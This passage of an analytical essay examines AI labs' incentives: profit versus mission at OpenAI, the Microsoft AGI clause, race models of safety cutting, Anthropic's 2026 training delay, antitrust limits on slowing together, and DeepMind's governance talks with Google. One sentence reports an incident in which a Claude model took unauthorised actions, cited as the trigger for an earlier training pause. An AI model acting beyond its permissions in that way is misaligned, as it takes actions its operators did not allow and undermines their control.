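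Externalities make *a* larger than it should be from the public's point of view, because customers pay for the output they receive and not for risks to other people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. They compare the cost of having an AI system do a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of checking the result, which depends on scarce human time. Because the first cost falls faster, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company then has a financial reason to deploy unverified systems, since it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. This is a theoretical forecast, and the paper also gives a reason for optimism. If unchecked output becomes plentiful, customers may pay a premium for output that someone has verified and will take responsibility for, which would turn some safety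 work into revenue work.

### AI developers as ordinary firms

Some advocates of regulation conclude that outsiders should stop asking what the labs' leaders believe and treat AI developers like any other profit-seeking companies. They argue that a lab that wants to influence the most advanced AI has to keep building it, and that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for the computing this requires. If a lab seemed likely to shelve a multibillion-dollar model for reasons beyond legal liability, its backers would do better to fund a less scrupulous rival or a team of their own. The labs that remain at the frontier will therefore be the ones that act as if they were maximizing profit, even if their founders would rather not.

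On this view, a protective board or charter lasts only until it costs somebody a lot of money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and within days he was back in charge. Voluntary safety frameworks are no more secure, since the managers who wrote them can rewrite them. A lab's policy staff may be thoughtful and worried about AI, but their employer will not keep paying them to design rules that would seriously hurt its business. Legislators should therefore treat their advice like that of a carmaker's lobbyists on exhaust standards, who are well informed and often right about the details but unlikely to volunteer the rule that would cost the company most. Advocates of this view make an exception for technical safety research, because the labs need much of it to build products that work.

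In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want to change the economy as well as the companies. They argue that competition, profit and speed are "misaligned with safety, ethics, and sustainability", and that an economy built around endless growth will produce AI that serves growth. They prefer to treat AI as a shared resource and favor tools over systems that act on their own. But their argument covers far more than the labs and would apply equally to a lab with an excellent board and one with a terrible board, so it offers little help in judging a particular release.

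The claim about investors is too strong. In March 2018 Altman planned to offer investors a return capped at fifty times their money. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed, reported that four or five large companies seemed willing to accept this just to get access to the technology. OpenAI's first for-profit round, in 2019, capped returns at a hundred times the investment. So investors did put money into a lab that promised to limit their profits and told them in writing that the mission came first. But a hundredfold cap would still let $10 million become $1 billion, and OpenAI dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring. Perhaps investors will accept a limit as long as it seems unlikely to affect them.

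Competition among frontier labs is also far from perfect. A corner shop that overpays for its stock soon closes, but a lab with more than $100 billion in cash, as Anthropic had in October, can afford some unprofitable decisions. Its leaders might use that freedom to pursue safety or less admirable goals. Companies in other industries sometimes keep expensive promises about carbon emissions because their managers believe in them or would be embarrassed to abandon them.

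The argument works better as advice to legislators than as a prediction. A law has to protect the public no matter who runs a lab next, so legislators can sensibly assume that the lab will put profit first, even if they suspect that its current chief executive would not. But that assumption can still be false, and it isn't evidence that a lab put profit first in any past decision.

### The mission as an instrument

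The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book on OpenAI, says the mission was useful to the company from the start. In a 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she explains that Altman was starting late and couldn't outspend Google, which employed many of the best researchers. She says he chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission as another way to attract talent and public goodwill. She points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman wrote that the best way to build a religion "is actually to build a company". Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and concluded that it often did the opposite of what it preached. For example, it kept secrets while praising openness, and competed hard while talking about collaboration.

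An email from Brockman seems to support her. On 31 January 2018 Musk complained to OpenAI's leaders that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that night with a plan for expansion and wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." He listed several things OpenAI must do to keep it, including to "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good to researchers. He also described the Partnership on AI, an industry body, as something Demis Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman plainly thought of moral reputation as something labs competed for.

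The rest of the list makes him look better. He wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". He wanted increasing work on safety, not the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions, and he wrote that it wouldn't matter who won the race if everyone died. A person can value a good reputation as a tool and also intend to deserve it, as most doctors do. He also didn't invent the phrase. *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI's post defending itself in its dispute with Musk, includes call notes from September 2017 in which Musk insisted that they "not lose moral high ground".

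Brockman wrote the email privately, but he was trying to keep a wealthy donor who cared about these things, so it doesn't settle whether he was sincere. It does show that OpenAI's leaders knew how useful the nonprofit form was to them in 2018, when they were short of money and competing with Google for staff. A cynic would expect them to give up that form once investors' money was more useful.

Researchers who study technological hype apply a similar argument to AGI itself. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits can justify almost any present harm. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed concerns about AI's energy use by arguing that people are unlikely to solve climate change without AI. The institute, which studies AI's effects on society, also thinks the continued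 promise of AGI helps companies keep attracting investment. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) say they think the goal blurs the distinction between hype and reality in science. They want researchers to pursue more specific and varied goals, and more people to help choose them.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such promises last. Ordinary hype fades when a product arrives and disappoints its buyers. He uses "deep hype" for promises that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified time. Nobody can check these promises now, so investors can go on believing them. The missions quoted earlier can't be checked now either, since none of them includes a date.

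The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are often quoted in support of the harsh view, but they make a different argument. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, they say that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety and benefiting humanity "to evade accountability". However, they trace the movement to a group of futurist beliefs, which they call TESCREAL, and those beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right, many of the people building AGI are following a mission, but it is a bad one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative. Even a correct history of these ideas would do little to explain why a company released a chatbot in one month and not another.

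Hao also describes OpenAI's staff as believers. She divides them into "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who fear that it will destroy humanity, and says both groups conclude that they must control the technology themselves. This is evidence against the claim that nobody took the mission seriously. The most plausible form of the harsh view is therefore the narrower claim that a few leaders used a mission that many of their employees sincerely believed in.

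### The $100 billion definition of AGI

Both groups of critics often cite OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under the terms that began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause would have kept the most powerful systems out of an ordinary commercial licence, in keeping with the lab's mission to benefit everyone. But a contract worth billions of dollars needs a definition of AGI that lawyers can apply, and the Charter's "most economically valuable work" is hard to apply.

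In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported a definition of AGI from a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. As Willison recounts, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The companies couldn't measure what they said they cared about, so they chose something they could measure. A system that sold advertisements very well might have met the definition, but curing malaria would have added nothing to the total if OpenAI gave the cure away.

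The definition also gave the two companies opposite interests. OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft gained from delay. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that such a threshold may reward "postponement, increased ambiguity around capabilities or definitional drift". They describe the threshold as a requirement that ChatGPT generate the profits, but the reported wording asked only for systems with the *ability* to do so. Somebody would therefore have had to forecast whether a system could generate $100 billion in profits, and the two companies could have disputed that forecast.

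OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025, agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

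Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have dropped the AGI clause. Their agreement of 27 April 2026 instead gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states this outright. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's own leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. That might have started a dispute over Microsoft's rights under the old clause, but it does not affect those rights under the published terms of the new deal.

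The history doesn't show whether OpenAI ever cared about the clause as a safeguard, because a greedy OpenAI would have wanted a way out of its licence to Microsoft as much as an idealistic one. The sequence of events fits the milder claim better. OpenAI started with a safeguard for the mission, agreed to a financial measure of it, and then gave up the safeguard when it wanted other things from Microsoft, including the freedom to sell through other cloud companies. The new terms do benefit the public in one way, since neither company now has a contractual reason to exaggerate or play down what its models can do.

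### What the founders gave up

Defenders of the labs can point to sacrifices. Brockman told Zilis in 2017 that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions of dollars by giving up what he could have earned at Google. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to give him, so at the time this was a real cost rather than an investment. By the costly-choice test, it is good evidence that he cared about something other than money.

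Other sacrifices are harder to judge. In their September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they were "happy to give up on the equity, personal control, make ourselves easily firable". Nobody accepted the offer, so they gave up little by making it. Their objection to Musk's terms is better evidence that they would make sacrifices for the mission. They told him the proposed structure could let him become a dictator with AGI, and within minutes he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to stay. They had risked losing their most important donor over who should control AGI. But they had also protected their own influence, so the mission wasn't the only thing at stake for them.

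The claim that AI companies talk about danger as a sales pitch has become harder to defend. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He puts the chance above 10% within the next decade and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company trying to reassure its customers would be unlikely to say this. But Hubinger's sincerity doesn't answer the milder critics. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best, yet it is still building the systems, which is roughly what those critics would expect of worried people under commercial pressure.

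Parts of the hype critique are also out of date. In 2025 Hao could say that there was no scientific evidence that anyone could build AGI, and the AI Now Institute could cite a survey in which most researchers doubted that larger versions of existing systems would get there. Since then the systems have improved greatly, and their makers earn large revenues from people who use them at work, so investors are no longer paying only for a promise. Belsunces Gonçalves's point still applies to the labs' stated goal of benefiting all of humanity. A lab can show that its model outperforms a programmer, but it can indefinitely postpone any check on whether AGI has met that goal.

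More generally, it is hard to infer motives from results. A cynical leader would release a model without waiting six weeks for more tests, but so would a sincere leader who accepts Amodei's argument that humanity is safer when careful companies stay in front, because that leader sees less benefit in waiting. In the earlier formula, the two leaders give the mission a different weight *w* and also disagree about *m*, the good that the delay would do, and an outsider observes neither. Studying only frontier labs adds another distortion. A founder who refused investors' terms in 2019 probably doesn't run a frontier lab today, so the surviving companies would look commercial even if most founders in the field had put the mission first.

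### What to expect if the critics are right

If money displaces sincere aims, a lab should make its expensive choices for the mission early, when it has less to lose, and make fewer of them as its shares become more valuable, even if the same people stay in charge. Safety work that customers or regulators can measure should survive better than slow research that nobody will buy. Directors and trustees who own no shares should sometimes overrule executives who do. If the two groups never disagree, either the executives are making unusually good decisions or separating oversight from ownership isn't working. If a new law made companies pay for the risks they impose on others, safety work should recover even if the managers stay the same.

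A stronger prediction of the ordinary-firms argument is that legal form will not matter. Faced with the same costs and rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI would behave like Meta, and a public benefit corporation would release a risky model about as soon as an ordinary company.

If a lab's mission is only a means to profit, we would expect the lab to accept losses for it only when it thinks it will recover the money through recruitment, goodwill or lighter regulation. We would also expect it to talk more about humanity when it is courting donors or nervous legislators, and less when it has all the money and staff it needs. Public sacrifices are weak evidence against this view, because a cynic can always explain them as advertising. An expensive refusal that the company kept secret, and that emerged only years later in a court filing, would be much harder to explain away.

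## The view that competition, more than any company's motives, sets the trade-off

On this view, the motives of the labs' leaders matter less than their critics think, because competition limits how cautious any lab can be. Suppose OpenAI's next chief executive had no interest in getting rich. She would still need billions of dollars' worth of computing power to stay at the frontier, and she would still compete with every other lab for a small group of researchers. If she held a model back for six months of tests, customers would move to Google or Anthropic, and some of her researchers would follow. She would therefore have good reasons to make many of the same decisions as a chief executive who wanted to be rich.

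The competition argument applies even to a lab with no investors, whereas the ordinary-firms argument depends on investors abandoning labs that give up profit. A lab funded by a billionaire's unlimited gift would still lose much of its influence over AI if it fell behind its competitors.

In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Demis Hassabis said AI labs are in probably "the most ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been, and that the race is "pretty life or death" for the companies in it (transcript in McDowell, 2026). He thinks the labs are in a prisoners' dilemma. All of them want to avoid a catastrophe, but a lab that takes longer to make a model safer gives an advantage to any lab that doesn't. He told Cleo Abram, on Huge Conversations, that he would have preferred scientists to build AGI together in an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took a decade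 or two longer.

He has also defended competition. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he says commercial pressures are "actually driving the right type of behavior", and mentions business customers. A year earlier, he told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe as it becomes more of a race. Both claims could be true if competition rewards companies for the kinds of safety that customers can check but penalises them for spending time on dangers customers can't see.

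Many of the labs' employees agree with him about the pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed this worry as a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Nobody in the model earns money, so it separates the effect of competition from that of greed.

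Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster).

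Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth

*s*(1 − *e*)

Or the follower can overtake. To do so it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. It then wins and succeeds with about that probability, so overtaking is worth

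*s* − *D*

The follower overtakes if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. With *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 1, the limit is 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. With *e* = 0.5, the limit is 0.6, and the risk is 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower would get 0.4 by letting the leader win and about 0.5 by overtaking.

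| Leader's advantage | Risk if *e* = 1 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 | Risk if *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| *D* = 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| *D* = 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The teams could reach the 70% risk gradually. The leader starts at full safety, and the follower sees that it can win with a safety level of 0.69. The leader cuts to 0.98 to get back in front, so the follower cuts to 0.67. Each team keeps responding sensibly to the other's last cut until the follower has no safety left to cut and the leader is at 0.3.

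Enmity doesn't have to come from greed, and a sincere mission may increase it. People will hate to lose if they believe that only they can be trusted with AGI, or if they fear that the winner will become a dictator, as Brockman and Sutskever did about Musk in 2017. But an investor with equal stakes in two labs would hardly care which won.

The *e* in the formula is the follower's enmity, so if the two teams had different levels of enmity, a selfless leader with a hostile rival behind it would face the same 70% risk as a selfish leader. This is the model's best support for the view that competition matters more than motives, but it depends on the leader being unable to commit to full safety whatever the follower does. If a selfless leader could make that commitment, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the risk would fall from 70% to about 30%. A leader that cared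 only about the outcome should prefer to lose on those terms. This is roughly the reasoning behind OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI and start assisting it.

More teams usually raise the risk, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and every team has *e* = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average risk of 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83% for five. The risk is 50% for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, even their own, because a leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts safety more than one that is guessing.

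### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues describe a single contest that one team wins outright. Real labs release a new model every few months, can learn from one another's accidents, and can earn billions of dollars in second place. Their customers sometimes pay for safety, and governments can punish recklessness. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) adds the possibilities that a follower may catch up without cutting safety and that a leader may wait until it understands its technology better. Most of these omissions make the 2013 model's race look more dangerous than a real one. But the model also assumes that teams know the odds of a disaster, and a lab that underestimates them will cut safety more than the formula predicts. The 70% illustrates how the incentives work and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

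In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause whenever it likes. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

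Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both firms slow down to match safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by 5% a year. In the simplest version of the model, the firms do better by pacing together only if racing carries a disaster risk above about 5% a year. Below that level, both prefer to race, even if they trust each other completely.

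The view that competition is to blame has trouble explaining cases where the public wants the firms to slow down but neither firm does. The public would lose far more in a disaster than the two firms' profits, so it might want them to slow down at a risk of 1% a year or much less. At 1%, however, the firms aren't in a prisoners' dilemma, and a treaty between them would change nothing because neither would want to sign it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to keep to a slower pace if they counted any of the public's losses as their own, so motives matter even in a model of pure competition.

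Hassabis's description fits better at higher levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range in which either racing or pacing can last, with each firm racing if it expects the other to. Above that range, only pacing lasts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game, in which two players choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Mutual recklessness is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and mutual safety is the only one above about 92%. Between those figures, both outcomes are stable. The exact figures depend on the game's payoffs, but the middle range is wide, and within it the outcome depends heavily on what the players expect of each other.

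The newer work also reverses the finding about information. Knowing about a close rival tempts the leader to cut corners in a single contest, but in a race that goes on for years, firms can use the same knowledge to check that each is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The labs are in a long race, which supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company.

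### Slowing down alone

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it discouraged hopes that it would slow down unilaterally. According to Mowshowitz, it promised investors that it would admit the outside evaluators but treated any further pacing as the whole industry's responsibility. It also said it expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded at "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Companies have legal reasons to describe every danger to their business in such filings, so Anthropic's statements may have been gloomier than its leaders' beliefs.

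About a month later, Anthropic did slow part of its work on its own. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

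The delay wasn't a response to any accident. Amodei said he wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than an earlier pause of several weeks, which followed two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had already paused some of its own training by then.

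Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would be giving up almost half of it. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the effect on dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. His estimate is so much smaller because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models during the delay, which will benefit the January training run.

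However, two or three days is a poor measure of what the delay achieves. If the new model is harder to steal and less likely to deceive its users, the six weeks will have been useful even if equally capable models arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The estimate is stronger evidence against the idea that one company can give society more time to prepare.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this wait to do more than the training delay if the company keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. It would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's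 model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants the law to impose, would add far less than the "extra year or two" he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

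Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would be using its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

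Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Tallarita's argument that safety decisions that hurt profits will lower the share price. But this was a single morning, and investors may have been responding to something else in a long essay. They may have judged, like Lifland, that the delay would cost very little. Anthropic couldn't have counted on the rise when it made the decision, so it still deserves some credit for taking the risk.

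The claim that no lab can slow down alone is therefore too strong. A lab in front can give up some of its lead for safety, as the formula *D*/*e* implies, while a lab that is barely keeping up has much less room to do so. In the 2013 model, the leader always uses its whole advantage for safety because it gains nothing by winning more easily. A real company can also use its advantage to take customers or get further ahead. Competition limits how cautious a lab can be, but the motives of the people running it affect how close it comes to that limit.

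### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would be more effective, but it could be illegal. In his September essay, Amodei asks AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He concedes that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release better products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the association, refusing to accept that competition itself was the problem.

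On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. This may be hard to prove, because American courts require more than similar behavior, and rivals who each say they would like to slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything. But the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague endorsements to a signed timetable, and the labs would need something like a timetable to escape a prisoners' dilemma.

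Antitrust law may keep rival labs from agreeing to slow down, but it doesn't stop a lab from delaying its own models, admitting evaluators or publishing its safety research. Companies can also campaign together for a new law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't cover joint lobbying. Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. Such a law would slow all the labs at once without any agreement among them, so a lab can't use antitrust law to justify opposing it.

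### The racers' part in the race

Critics complain that the labs talk about the race as if it were outside their control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks those practices are still badly inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade-off. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says a company has more influence on its rivals' safety when it leads, but adds in a footnote that it has some influence even when it doesn't. Anthropic could therefore have given up some speed and kept part of its influence, so trying to lead was a choice, even if competition made it attractive.

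The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports a similar complaint about the employees' statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself. This complaint is less persuasive, because helping to start a race doesn't give a company the power to end it. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT tomorrow, Google, Meta and several Chinese labs would carry on.

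The companies can choose which rules to support, and they have the money to promote their positions. In 2024, according to their federal disclosures, Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Much larger sums have since gone into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

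Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposite sides of the debate over strict AI rules. Competition can't explain the difference, because they face much the same rivals. If competition alone explained how the labs behave, they should all want strict rules, since a rule that binds every lab removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. The two sides may disagree about which rules would work or how large the danger is.

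Anthropic's gift isn't proof of virtue either. It was less than 0.02% of the $131 billion the company held in October, and strict rules could help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast the race should go. However, some of what Amodei asks for would be inconvenient for a leading company. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he opposes weakening AI companies' liability for the harm they cause. The waiting period would also matter most to the lab with the best new model, since that lab would gain the most from using it straight away. Anthropic has so far imposed a 14-day wait on itself and asked the government to impose one of at least 60 days on everyone.

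## Who decides when a lab and its parent disagree? Google and DeepMind

Anthropic could impose a waiting period on itself because it has no parent company, but Google DeepMind would need consent from Google, which owns the lab outright and can choose who runs it. A wholly owned lab can keep its own priorities only if its parent signs away some of its power or the lab's leaders can persuade the parent's leaders. People who think profit serves the mission expect persuasion to work, because good research eventually makes money for the parent. Critics expect the parent to take control once the research becomes valuable, and those who blame competition expect this when a rival pulls ahead.

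DeepMind's founders spent about seven years trying to negotiate limits on Google's power, and Demis Hassabis has relied on persuasion since. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), excerpted in the magazine Colossus, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Hassabis gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews, so the book probably covers his side best, but Mallaby also drew on people who have fallen out with Hassabis, including his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

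### What Google agreed to in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, gives the price as $600 million, while Euronext puts it at around $650 million. Hassabis didn't have to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to fund its research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep the lab separate and in London while giving it access to Google's money and computers. Google also agreed to keep the lab's technology out of military use.

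The most important condition was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that it put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, sat on the panel. If the first account is right, Google agreed in advance not to control the most valuable technology DeepMind might ever make. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the contract, so we have only anonymous sources for its terms.

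Even on their account, the contract covered AGI, which DeepMind didn't have, and left Google free to decide almost everything that happened before AGI arrived. Someone would also have had to decide when AGI had arrived, a question that later complicated OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

An attempt to involve outsiders soon failed. A safety board that included Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. By the end of that year both men were backing OpenAI, which had started partly as a rival to DeepMind. An executive at Google could reasonably have concluded that independent overseers have conflicts of interest of their own.

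### Project Mario

Mallaby writes that the founders then proposed a stronger arrangement, called Project Mario. DeepMind would have a nine-member board, with three members from the lab, three from Alphabet and three independents. Winning a vote would take five members, so if each company's members voted together, either side would need two of the independents.

Suppose each independent member sides with DeepMind with probability *q*, and each decides separately. DeepMind then wins a disputed vote with probability

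3*q*² − 2*q*³

DeepMind wins half of its disputes with Alphabet if *q* is 0.5, 78% if *q* is 0.7, and 22% if *q* is 0.3. Under ordinary ownership, it can't outvote its parent. DeepMind's chances would therefore have depended heavily on who chose the independent members, and a lab with a famous mission might have expected them to be sympathetic.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was strategically important to search and cloud computing. If DeepMind had wanted its best researchers to spend a year on biology when Google needed them to improve its search engine, Google could have lost the dispute because two members of the proposed board, who worked for neither company, disagreed with it. This was a strong commercial objection. It also implied that Google would become less willing to let the lab go as the lab's work became more useful.

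The founders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman promised $1 billion of it. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, or about $360 million, so $5 billion would have covered almost fourteen years of losses at that rate. But the losses were likely to grow, as OpenAI's costs later did.

Even with outside money, DeepMind couldn't become independent without Google's agreement. The founders could resign, but they couldn't take the company or its technology with them. Their best threat was that the staff might follow them. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. Google had good reason to prefer a semi-independent DeepMind to losing its researchers to Facebook or Apple.

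That threat may explain how far the talks got. In 2018 they produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points, which included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years. This was $1.5 billion a year, about four times the lab's loss in 2017. The deal then collapsed. The money would have protected DeepMind well for a while, but OpenAI's $110 billion round in 2026 was more than seven times the ten-year total. To stay at the frontier, an independent DeepMind would have had to ask Alphabet or other investors for more, and they could have asked for changes to the board in return.

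### The panel that watched DeepMind Health

During these talks, DeepMind was also experimenting with outside oversight. Suleyman had started a health division in February 2016, which built Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed access to sensitive medical records, and many people disliked the idea of Google getting them, so Suleyman set up a panel of independent reviewers.

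Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel of nine reviewers. His paper, *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, describes powers that few company advisers have. The reviewers had their own budget, could investigate anything except confidential patient data, and had no duty to keep secrets. They hired a security firm to inspect everything from the app's code to the data centre, and published its full report, including the failings it found. When critics accused DeepMind of exceeding its legal role in handling patient data, the reviewers commissioned their own legal advice. That advice cleared DeepMind, and the data regulator later took the same view but found serious failings at the hospital.

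However, the reviewers could only investigate, advise and publish. One of them, Mike Bracken, asked Suleyman to give them the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it. Suleyman scoffed, according to Hodson's sources, and Bracken left in December 2017 because he feared the panel was just for show. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. Huppert told Hodson that the freedom to speak openly had made the panel more radical than Bracken expected.

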